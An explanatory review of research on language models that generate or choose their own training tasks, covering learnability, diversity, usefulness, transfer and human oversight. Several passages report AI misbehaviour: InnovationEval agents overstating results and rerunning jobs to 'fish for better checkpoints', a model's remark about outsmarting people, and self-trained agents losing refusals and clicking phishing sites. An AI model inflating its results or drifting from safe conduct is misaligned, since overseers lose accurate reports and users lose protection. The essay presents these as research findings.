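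Repeated rounds of training do not always lead to decline. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains a model on questions the model writes about images it generates with code. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. Five rounds is only one more than in R-Zero's largest test, so it is unclear whether accuracy would keep rising with further training.

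### Making the tasks differ

The simplest way to keep questions varied is to penalize the proposer for repetition. R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by how many runs of words they share, and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch in its group. If 64 of 128 questions are about trains, each loses 0.5, so a train question that the solver answers correctly half the time, the ideal rate, gets 0.5. A one-off question that the solver answers correctly 70% of the time gets about 0.59. Without the penalty, the mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8%, losing half of the gain from training.

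The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the next batch can repeat the last one. It also compares wording, so a problem about trains rewritten to be about boats might go unpenalized. The GPS method in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* avoids the first limitation when choosing from a fixed pool, because it also compares prompts with those in recent batches.

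Changing the examples that the proposer sees, as *Absolute Zero* does, makes repetition less likely. Wilf and colleagues found that 45.3% of proposals were distinct when they drew new examples from the growing store of problems for each request, compared with 29.3% when the examples never changed. With changing examples, the solver also ended up with 2.3 times as many distinct problems that it could solve.

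They also varied the difficulty of the problems they requested. Requesting an equal mix, from easy problems to ones the solver had never solved, gave an average score of 43.3%, compared with 41.7% for requesting only hard problems. The proposer had only loose control over difficulty. The average pass rate was 0.55 for problems intended to be easy and 0.36 for those intended to be hard.

Outside material can also add variety, but when training time is fixed, mixing subjects can lower scores in each one. The SPICE model averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning when trained only on questions about mathematical documents. With general documents only, it scored 44.4% and 37.0%. With both, it scored 50.6% and 35.0%. The mix gave the best average over all eleven tests, but the model trained only on a subject's own documents scored higher in that subject.

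Human-written tasks can supply both variety and correct answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) extends R-Zero by giving the Challenger a few human-written problems as examples. The Solver then trains on medium-difficulty problems from both the human-written and self-written sets.

In R-Zero, the model averaged 50.6% on seven mathematics tests after training on human-labelled problems, 49.9% after training on its own, and 51.0% after training on a mix of both, so mixing made little difference. Training on self-written problems first and human-labelled ones afterwards worked better, beating human-labelled problems alone by 2.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model's score fell from 51.3% to 49.6% when the self-written stage was extended to a third round, so the human-labelled problems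 raised the score without stopping the decline.

### New wording and new skills

All of these remedies need a measure of how different two tasks are, and a proposer can satisfy most such measures with only small changes. Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Jeff Clune responded to this problem in 2024 with OMNI-EPIC, a system that trains simulated robots. They argue that any formula for novelty will have loopholes, so that an endless series of bridges in different colours could count as novel. A language model, they argue, has instead learned a rough sense of what people find interesting from the large amount of human writing in its training data.

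OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks the robots have learned and tasks they have failed. A language model reads the entries closest to the current one and describes a new task meant to be neither too easy nor too hard. It then writes the program for the simulated world, including the rewards and the test for success. Before training, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. If the robot fails to learn an accepted task, the system can rewrite it in an easier form. Removing either the archive or the interestingness check made the tasks less diverse.

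Faldor and colleagues measured diversity from numerical representations of the tasks' descriptions and code, which reflect a task's setting as well as the skill it requires. By that measure, crossing a bridge over lava and crossing a bridge over a river are different tasks, but a robot may learn the same way of walking from both. A language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting has the same problem, because it is based on the task's description rather than on what the robot has to learn. The model can also favour only what people have already written about as interesting.

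Two tasks can also look alike but need different skills. SPICE's questions about the Moon's diameter and the alien eclipse come from the same passage and share a number, but the first needs only reading or recall, while the second needs reasoning about proportions. A rule that penalised similar wording might well discard the better question. Explorer-Zero's bonus for using different kinds of action comes closer to measuring differences in skill, because opening a fridge and heating an apple require different actions.

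A more direct test would be to train the solver on one group of tasks and measure how much its pass rate rises on another. If the pass rate rises as much on the second group as on the first, the two groups probably exercise the same skill, even if they look different. Each comparison requires a training run, which is probably why designers compare words, text representations or types of action instead.

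## Whether an informative task is a useful one, and who decides

Training a model on one group of tasks and testing it on another would also show whether the first group was worth training on. A task is useful if practice on it makes the model better at something people want done. A valid, informative task that is unlike every other task in the store may still not be useful.

Suppose each training task is to count the words in a generated paragraph that have a prime number of letters and write the total in base seven. A short program can check any answer, and the generator can produce unlimited paragraphs and lengthen them until the model succeeds half the time. Learnability is then at its maximum, so LILO would fill its batches with these tasks, though nobody needs the answers. The practice might still help if it made the model more careful at counting in general, but the pass rate doesn't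 show whether it does.

The mathematics behind learnability covers only the effect of a small training step, of size β, on the trained task itself. The effect on another score that people care about, such as the share of expense reports filed correctly, is

change in target score ≈ β × (length of task's gradient) × (length of target's gradient) × cos(angle between them)

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if a step that helps with one harms the other. In an invented example, the prime-letter puzzle has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with the expense-report score, while a spreadsheet task that the model rarely solves has a gradient of length 0.4 and a cosine of 0.5. The spreadsheet task raises the target score four times as much per step (0.20 against 0.05), although the puzzle is far more informative.

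Learnability and regret estimate, at best, the size of a task's gradient, but not whether that gradient points in a useful direction. In most methods so far, the direction depends on decisions people made beforehand, when they picked the task pool, wrote the generators or named a topic. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that LILO has no measure of whether a question is "worth learning".

One way around the problem is to choose the target setting first. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that examines an agent's attempts in one setting, identifies the capabilities it lacks there, and builds training tasks for each. It trains a separate small add-on to the model's weights for each capability, then combines the add-ons. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service work, the pass rate rose from 32.9% to 48.2% over 5,120 rollouts, while ordinary GRPO with the same number of rollouts finished at 37.8%.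 The separate add-ons may explain part of that lead, since they keep one skill from overwriting another and the GRPO run's performance fell partway through. People chose customer service as the target, so the system did not have to determine which kind of work was worth improving at.

### Learnable questions that don't help

LILO's experiments show that the same questions can be useful for one purpose and not another. When Foster and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on a mixed collection of mathematics questions, choosing the learnable ones led to higher scores than random choice on four of the five tests, but did no better on the fifth, AIME.

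The clearest failure was Oat-Zero-1.5B, the heavily trained model that hardly improved on learnable questions. Foster and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked capacity, forgotten old questions, or overfitted, learning the training questions in a way that didn't carry over to others.

These explanations predict different things. If the model is overfitting, its pass rate on the training questions should climb while the test score stays flat. If it is forgetting, its pass rate should fall on questions it had already mastered, which means the cosine between new and old questions is negative. If it is out of capacity, its overall pass rate on the training questions should hardly rise. Foster and colleagues leave the matter to future work, but their other runs make overfitting plausible. On GSM8K, the model that solved nearly 95% of the training questions solved fewer than 60% of new ones.

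A fourth possible explanation is that Oat-Zero had already trained on these same questions. After long training on one pool, the questions that still give mixed results probably include unusually many with vague wording or wrong answer keys, because the model has already mastered most of the sound ones it could learn. High learnability would then be a less reliable sign of a good question late in training than at the start.

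### Can a model tell in advance what will help?

A capable language model could, in principle, recognize that nobody needs the prime-letter puzzle. It is harder to establish whether models can judge real training data this way, because most experiments give them part of the answer.

The data company Scale AI released a test called RSI Bench on 2 December 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them. About 60 researchers contributed 45 problems from AI development, including choosing training data (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). The agent gets a working baseline, a script for checking its progress, and up to 12 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. Its score is the share of the gap it closes between the baseline and the best possible result. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of a set of test questions and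 the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 available points, or 71%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 13 models tested, closed 29.7% of the gap on average over all 45 problems, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai report no separate figure for choosing training data, so the 29.7% measures skill at AI research in general. The best possible result is also often unattainable, so the percentage shouldn't be read like an exam mark. The agents' mistakes are more informative here than the average. They stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts.

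Even a high score on the data problems would answer only part of the question, because people have already decided what counts as an improvement and given the agents a script to measure it as often as they like.

In another test, InnovationEval, the agents had more computing power. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their results were compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for training time, or 35% on a generous count, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real gain.

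Both models overstated their results. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This matters for choosing tasks because the obvious way for a model to test whether a task is useful is to train on it and look for a gain. Suppose luck alone typically moves a finished run's score by two points. The best of five runs on a worthless set of tasks will then look about 2.3 points better than it is, which is more than many gains that designers report for choosing prompts well.

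Newer models have since attempted the same problem, but their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of it. The experiment is therefore less informative about these models, though it does show that knowing a good method was not enough to match its results.

Models do much better when people fix the problem and a separate agent writes the code. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested whether a model can choose experiments well on eight open-ended research problems, comparing it with the best attempt by a human expert on each. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the experts with 2.3 times less computing (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have not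 accelerated in the same way.

Choosing experiments to reach a stated goal is similar to choosing training tasks to reach one, so Sherburn's result is a good reason to expect models to become useful at choosing training tasks. It's weaker evidence that they can choose the goal.

### What happens when the goal is vague

*Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a one-sentence goal, such as "become a better physicist". The agents chose their own data and training methods and judged for themselves whether they had improved. Experts had written 520 hidden test questions across six such goals. The agents ran the training without trouble, but gains from changing the model's weights were rare and unstable. They often trained on data that didn't match the goal and relied on tests of their own that were too narrow. Further training sometimes erased earlier gains.

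Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, ran a similar experiment with Qwen3.8-27B. The model could change its own weights, its scaffold, or both, over ten rounds of up to three hours each. Each accepted version carried out the next round. The table shows four runs in which the model never learned which tests it would face.

| Goal | What the model changed | GPQA Diamond (%) | AIME 2026 (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
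|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | nothing | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Left open | scaffold | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | scaffold and weights | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Acting with tools | scaffold | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | scaffold and weights | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions, Terminal-Bench has 89 practical computing tasks, and the SimpleQA set used in this experiment has 500 short factual questions. Some of the differences are small. The AIME gain in the open run is three more correct answers out of 90, and the Terminal-Bench gain in the tools run is two more tasks out of 89.

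Each run improved the model on something and made it worse on something else. In the knowledge run, the SimpleQA score rose from 82% to 85% and then 88% as new versions took over, but the score on GPQA Diamond, which also depends on knowledge, fell by 12.2 points. Nothing in the loop could catch this loss, because the software that managed the versions accepted any new one that was valid and would run, without checking whether the model had improved.

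More precise goals usually helped. On Terminal-Bench, the model scored 9.0% with an open goal, 14.6% when told to get better at using tools, and 18.0% when told the name of the test and given its feedback. On SimpleQA, however, the model scored 88.0% with the vaguer knowledge goal and did worse when told the name of the test. When Qu, Fan and colleagues put a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, in charge of improving the same Qwen model, the results were no better overall than when Qwen directed itself.

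These runs are only loosely about training tasks, since most of them changed only the scaffold. But choosing which ability to work on comes before choosing a task, and the model's choices of ability were good for some purposes and harmful for others.

### The decisions people keep

Even when a model writes its own tasks, people still make at least four decisions that shape what it practises:

- **The seeds.** *Absolute Zero* needs almost none, but SPICE depends on a collection of web documents and *Self-Questioning Language Models* on a topic that people supply.
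- **The verifier.** Python can check the output of a program but not the tact of an email, so tasks about tact never enter the loop in *Absolute Zero*.
- **The reward.** Besides the formula for the proposer, Zhao and colleagues set a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a badly formatted one. Their general formula also has a constant that fixes how much solving tasks counts relative to proposing them.
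- **The stopping rule.** The loop in *Absolute Zero* could run for ever. People decide when to end it, usually by watching scores on tests that they picked. This matters a good deal in *R-Zero*, where the models got worse if training ran for too many rounds.

Usefulness is mostly considered in the last decision, when the developers keep or discard a method according to the mathematics and coding tests that Zhao and colleagues report. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's pass rate and does not take those tests into account.

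People give up the chance to read each prompt before the model trains on it. *Absolute Zero* can add up to 192 tasks at every step, 64 of each kind, or about 38,000 in a run of 200 steps. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need 80 days to read them all. In practice, somebody reads a sample or a program checks the tasks.

Qu, Fan and colleagues also kept the tests and version history on a separate system that the model couldn't edit. Given how the agents in InnovationEval treated their own results, such a loop seems to need at least this safeguard.

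### What self-chosen tasks do to a model's behaviour

A model trained on prompts that nobody has read may pick up something its developers never intended. Zhao and colleagues raised this concern after their Llama-3.1-8B model made a remark about outsmarting people, which they call the "uh-oh moment". They report that such passages turned up occasionally, which is a reason to look further but doesn't measure how common they are.

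In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion weights before and after training with *Absolute Zero*. The tests included HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a second model judges whether each reply is safe. The researchers also tested the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, trained with AgentGen, a method that has a model generate simulated environments and planning tasks. Every model gave fewer safe responses after training on self-generated tasks.

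The researchers then repeated the *Absolute Zero* training with two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe replies fell gradually throughout, although the training tasks contained nothing openly harmful.

The formula for useful tasks suggests how this can happen. The solver's reward depends on correct outputs in the right format and doesn't count refusals of dangerous requests. A step that makes the model better at predicting what a program prints may also make it slightly less likely to refuse, if the step has a small negative cosine with one that would train refusal. Nothing in the reward corrects these small losses, so they can add up.

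Self-written tasks may not have caused the decline in safety, though. Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier self, and that comparison can't separate the effect of self-chosen tasks from the effect of any further training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless, human-collected data also weakened its refusals. Several of the models Shao and colleagues tested were also base models, with little or no training in refusing anything. Some of their initial "safe" replies may have been merely incoherent, and such replies become rarer as a model learns to answer properly. That can't explain the decline in the Llama model, which its developers had trained to refuse. The missing experiment is to train two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on its own tasks and one on human-written ones, and run the same safety tests on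 both.

SEAgent, an agent that uses a computer, generates practice tasks for the steps where it recently failed and makes the tasks harder as it improves. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had earlier refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had earlier avoided.

Shao and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter *Absolute Zero* model a short round of safety training at the end, which only partly restored the lost behaviour. The share of safe replies rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where the model had started. They didn't try mixing safety tasks into the loop itself, where the reward could have countered the drift as it happened. Doing that would require people to choose some of the prompts again.

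### Whether people should stay in the loop

Zhao and colleagues want a model to improve "entirely without human intervention", for two reasons. Expert-written tasks are expensive, as the market for them shows, and writing them may become unsustainable as models need ever harder ones. And if AI systems surpass people, human-designed tasks may limit how far those systems can improve. They point to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself without studying human games.

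The comparison between AlphaZero and a general assistant is limited because only AlphaZero had a complete definition of success. The rules of Go define winning, and winning was all anyone wanted from the program, so every game it played against itself was practice at the right task. No similar rules connect the puzzles a language model sets itself to the work people want from it, such as preparing expense reports. People have to supply that connection at some point, if only by choosing when to stop training.

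Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, reject the goal of autonomous self-improvement. They argue that it is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence, and that researchers should build AI that is good at doing research together with people. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) has since taken up the idea. The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Foerster also worked on LILO, and that paper ends by looking forward to agents that expand human knowledge on their own.

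The evidence on speed is mixed and changing quickly. The agents in InnovationEval slowed researchers down because someone had to check every result, and in Explorer-Zero the best scores came from training on self-written tasks followed by human-made ones. But Sherburn's result means that on a well-defined problem, having a person choose the experiments may already be slower and more expensive than automating the choice. Weston and Foerster's claim is most convincing for deciding what problem to solve, which is the part of the work that Sherburn held fixed.

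Shao and colleagues' safety findings support keeping people involved, but a person who spent the 80 days reading every training task would probably have approved them all, because none was openly harmful. The decline in safety showed up only in tests of the model itself, on requests unrelated to its training tasks.

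## Whether automated choice widens what a model can improve on

When developers report that a model has extended its abilities by training on tasks that software chose, they may mean any of five things:

1. The model learned the same skill in fewer steps or hours.
2. It reached a higher score on the same kind of task.
3. It solved problems that it had never solved before, however often it tried.
4. It improved at kinds of task that it never practised.
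5. It kept improving after it had learned all it could from a fixed pool.

Automated choice doesn't widen what a model can improve on if it only helps the model reach the same score faster. A higher score might be a sign of widening, but a model that goes from solving half of all Countdown puzzles to solving 70% may be solving puzzles that used to be beyond it, or only failing less often on puzzles it could already solve some of the time.

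### Faster and higher on the same kind of task

There is good evidence that automated choice speeds up training. LILO, for example, matched the best score of random choice in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. Automated choice often raises final scores too, though usually by only a few points. The main exception is the dice task, where Frontier Learning was still improving long after the other methods had levelled off at less than half its score.

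A higher score may not mean that the model can solve more problems. In a small student experiment, a model with half a billion weights was trained on Countdown puzzles. A program sorted about 490,000 puzzles into easy, medium and hard, and an algorithm favoured whichever group the model was solving closest to 40% of the time. After 100 updates the model solved 49.1% of test puzzles in a single attempt, against 44.6% for a model trained on randomly chosen puzzles. With 16 attempts at each puzzle, both models solved 74.0%, so choosing the puzzles had made the model more reliable on those it could already solve.

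The students also had a second small model write new puzzles. A program removed those that were unsolvable or outside the usual range, and the remaining 603 supplied half of the training prompts. In this comparison, which had different training settings, the model trained on the mixture solved 43.0% of test puzzles in a single attempt and 74.0% within 16 attempts, compared with 43.1% and 78.0% for a model trained only on the existing puzzles.

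This is weak evidence against generating tasks in general, because the proposer never learned from the solver's results, each figure comes from one training run, and the difference at 16 attempts is two puzzles out of 50. Still, it makes sense that 603 new puzzles would add little to a pool of 490,000 of the same kind. Generating tasks should matter more where no such pool exists.

The largest reported gains are from Ornith-1.5, which writes its own tasks and scaffolds. In Ornith's own tests, the 397-billion-weight version scored 86.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 77.5% for Ornith-1.0. With Claude Code as the scaffold instead, the score rose from 78.2% to 85.2%. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, it rose from 8% to 56%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it rose from 30.2% to 44.6% without tools.

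These gains cover many kinds of work, but without an ablation they don't show how much the self-written tasks contributed. One could test this by training a copy of the model for as long, with the same self-written scaffolds, on a fixed set of human-made tasks. People also still steer the task writing. According to Ornith, each cycle starts from an environment or codebase and some general instructions about the type of task, so the gains may be broad just because those instructions are. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, rose only from 78.9% to 79.6%.

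### Drawing out abilities or adding them

The Countdown result illustrates, on a small scale, the general objection that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If that is right, choosing better tasks can draw out those abilities faster but cannot extend them.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average is 16% with one attempt and 99.7% with 256, because it almost always solves even B in that many tries. Training then raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.1%. The average with one attempt nearly triples, to 45%, but the average with 256 attempts falls to 61%. The trained model is much more useful to anyone who asks once, but it now usually fails to solve B even in 256 attempts.

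Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning often improved pass@k only when k was small, and that for large k the trained models often did worse than the base models, according to the summary in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026). One interpretation is that training concentrates probability on answers the model already gave fairly often. Other researchers have measured substantial rises in pass@k after training, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes both positions.

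Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, repeated Yue and colleagues' test on models with 3 and 7 billion weights trained with *Absolute Zero*. On two coding tests and AIME, the trained models did better than the base models at small k and worse at large k. The difference at large k wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may preserve the base model's range better than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but there was no sign that it extended the range.

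They also give a theoretical reason. For the solver, self-play is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks that the proposer writes, and such training can't give any probability to a solution that the base model gives none. This is true, but a language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking the argument rules out no solution. In practice, a solution has to be likely enough to turn up among the rollouts, and training on other tasks can make it so.

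*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving the simple steps, which the model can then combine into longer solutions that it never produced before. As an invented example, suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, and even 256 attempts have only a 22% chance of including a correct solution. If practice on easier tasks raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. The model would almost never have learned anything from GRPO on the ten-step problem itself, because all eight rollouts in nearly every group would have failed.

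When a model learns to combine steps it could already perform, whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. Task choice does more than save time here, because a person or a program has to find the easier tasks that exercise the right steps. It is much less clear whether a model can learn steps it did not acquire in pretraining.

Studies of models' internal activity haven't settled the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity linked to kinds of reasoning. It found 13 whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end, and it treats them as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch. Most of the other reasoning features already existed in the base model and only grew stronger.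 *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for arithmetic. It found that training changed the probabilities of the final outputs but not the model's internal representation of its own reasoning errors. Both results could be true, since they concern different parts of the model, but neither would by itself show that a model can solve a problem it couldn't solve before training.

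Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 result from Yiping Wang and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on a single example can almost match training on thousands. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from drawing out habits the model already had, such as working step by step and checking results.

Ordinary test scores are therefore a poor way to judge task choice. If one problem produces most of the available gain, methods that pick excellent tasks and methods that pick mediocre ones will get similar scores, which is roughly what the comparisons of selection methods found. To tell the methods apart, researchers need problems that the habits alone won't solve.

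### Problems that no attempt had solved

Showing the model solutions is one way to get it past such problems. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training a model to imitate a stronger one raises pass@k where reinforcement learning doesn't.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined imitation with a curriculum. Their software lets the model try each training problem up to 256 times, three times over, and records how many attempts it needs to succeed. It then picks ten problems that took slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that the model only just failed to solve in 256. A teacher model writes worked solutions to these 20, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that shifts towards harder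 ones as it improves. The whole procedure runs three times.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. That is direct evidence that a model can learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and 60 worked solutions is a small amount of help. But the ordinary training had no teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing problems near the model's limit and how much came from the solutions. Finding that limit also takes a lot of computation. It can take 768 attempts at a single problem in each round, where ordinary training might make eight or 16.

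In *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model decides for itself when it needs a teacher. It writes a short program, as in *Absolute Zero*, and predicts how many of its eight attempts to work out the program's output will succeed. The reward for writing a task is 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual pass rates, so predicting five successes in eight when the model manages three earns 0.75. The average reward passed 0.6 after about 50 steps, which is modest, since always predicting four out of eight would guarantee at least 0.5. The reward doesn't favour hard tasks. A trivial task earns the full 1 if the model predicts eight successes out of eight, so any pressure towards moderate difficulty has to come from the instructions, which ask for it.

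If all attempts at a task fail, the software may request a solution from a model ten times as large. It mostly does so when the task has a low predicted pass rate and its text is unfamiliar to the solver. This happened for 157 of 12,800 tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's average on the mathematics tests rose from 21.0% to 28.0% without the larger model's solutions and to 32.3% with them.

The choice of which tasks got help seems to have mattered. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the same amount of help without regard to difficulty or novelty, the average was only 28.4%. Doubling the help gave 27.9%, no better than giving none. They suspect that too many outside solutions disrupted the model's own way of reasoning. These averages are noisy, though. More than half of the gain from outside help comes from one test, AMC 2023, on which the model answered 16 of 40 questions correctly instead of 11.

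A model that can't ask for solutions has to write its own intermediate problems, and the most thorough test of this is in theorem proving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. For each statement the model hasn't yet proved, a copy of the model called the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related one. A second copy, the Solver, tries to prove both. A third, the Guide, rates how relevant the new statement is to the original and how cleanly it is written.

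The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's rating multiplied by 1 minus the Solver's pass rate. The reward is zero if the Solver never proves the statement or if the statement ranks among the easiest 30% of its batch. If the Solver proves a new statement in two of eight attempts and the Guide rates it 0.5 out of 1, the raw reward is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375.

Bailey and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning in Lean. They compared their method with the best of three kinds of further reinforcement learning on the 3,323 statements alone. That baseline never proved 1,346 of the statements. The model trained with stepping stones eventually proved almost 10% of those, or about 130.

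The comparison somewhat favors the method. The baseline's score on these statements is zero by definition, and a second run of the baseline would probably have proved a few of them by luck. The run with stepping stones also produced 8 million outputs, against 4 million for the baseline. The finding that the 7-billion-weight model overtook DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight prover calls for similar caution, because the larger model had four attempts at each statement, while the smaller one had by then produced about 1,900 outputs for every statement in the set.

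The ablations are more convincing. When the Conjecturer wrote statements without seeing a target and without the Guide, many were suitably hard for the Solver, but the Solver proved no more of the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. So practice on suitably hard statements wasn't enough; the statements also had to lead toward the targets. In the full method, the Solver trained on more of a target's stepping stones as it got closer to proving that target, as one would expect if they were helping.

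This is good evidence that a model can write tasks that bring unsolved problems within reach. But people chose the targets, which were all statements to prove in Lean.

### Practice on code, gains in mathematics

*Absolute Zero* makes the best-known claim that training on self-chosen tasks improves a model at other kinds of work. In it, the model writes and solves only tasks about short programs. After this training, the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B rose by 10.9 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder by 15.2. Six models that other researchers had trained on human-made coding tasks gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

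That last figure is not a fair comparison, because the models had different starting points. Four of the six began from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained as an assistant and which scored 37.0% in mathematics before any coding practice, so it had less room to improve in this way. The other two began from the Coder version and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' figures to compare models that share a starting point.

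| Starting model | Training tasks | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 human-collected mathematics questions | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 human-collected mathematics questions | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | self-written code tasks | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
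| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 human-collected coding tasks, better of two runs | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | self-written code tasks | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | human-collected mathematics questions | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | self-written code tasks | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |

With the Coder version of Qwen2.5-7B, training on self-written tasks clearly beat training on human-made coding tasks, mostly because of larger gains in mathematics, which neither model trained on. With the plain version, training on the 57,000 human questions gave better results overall. The same was true of Llama, which gained 4.5 points from the human questions and 3.2 from self-written tasks. Zhao and colleagues report a 1.8-point lead over earlier models, but they compare their result for the Coder version (50.4%) with that of a rival that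 started from the plain version (48.6%).

Training on tasks the model didn't write can also improve its performance in other subjects. Training on the 57,000 mathematics questions raised the plain model's coding score by 3.6 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points it gained from writing and solving programs. Each kind of practice helped with the other subject, as one would expect if both mainly taught the model to reason more carefully at length.

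After *Absolute Zero*, the two Qwen models scored 38.4% and 39.1% in mathematics, only a little above the Instruct model's 37.0% after its developers' usual training. That training may well have included mathematics, so the comparison isn't exact. But it also suggests that much of the gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points came from general habits that a raw model lacks and an assistant already has. Training drew more out of the stronger models. The 14-billion-weight Coder model went from 20.2% to 43.0% in mathematics, and the 3-billion-weight one from 18.8% to 26.5%.

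The result for the smallest model may not be robust. When Zhang and colleagues ran *Absolute Zero* as a baseline on the 3-billion-weight Coder model, the model's mathematics average rose by only 1.3 points, from 21.0% to 22.3%, compared with 7.7 points in the original experiment. Its score on the 500 MATH questions fell from 49.0% to 43.6%. Zhang and colleagues averaged the tests slightly differently and may have used other training settings, but neither seems likely to explain the smaller gain unless the method is very sensitive to its settings.

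Other work on transfer is just as mixed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves or improves several other abilities more reliably than training by imitation, but that gains on some optimisation problems came from superficial shortcuts. It also reports that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers. It attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the target task.

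Mathematics and programming are closely related, and a Qwen model has been trained on a great deal of both before it writes its first task. *Absolute Zero* therefore shows transfer to a subject left out of that round of training, which is a much weaker result than transfer to a subject the model had never been trained on.

### Transfer from a blank start

An experiment can rule out earlier learning by starting from random weights. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language that can in principle express any computation. Each program outputs a string of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each byte from those before it, as in ordinary pretraining. All its training data comes from these programs, and neither model is ever trained on text,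 images or sound that people produced.

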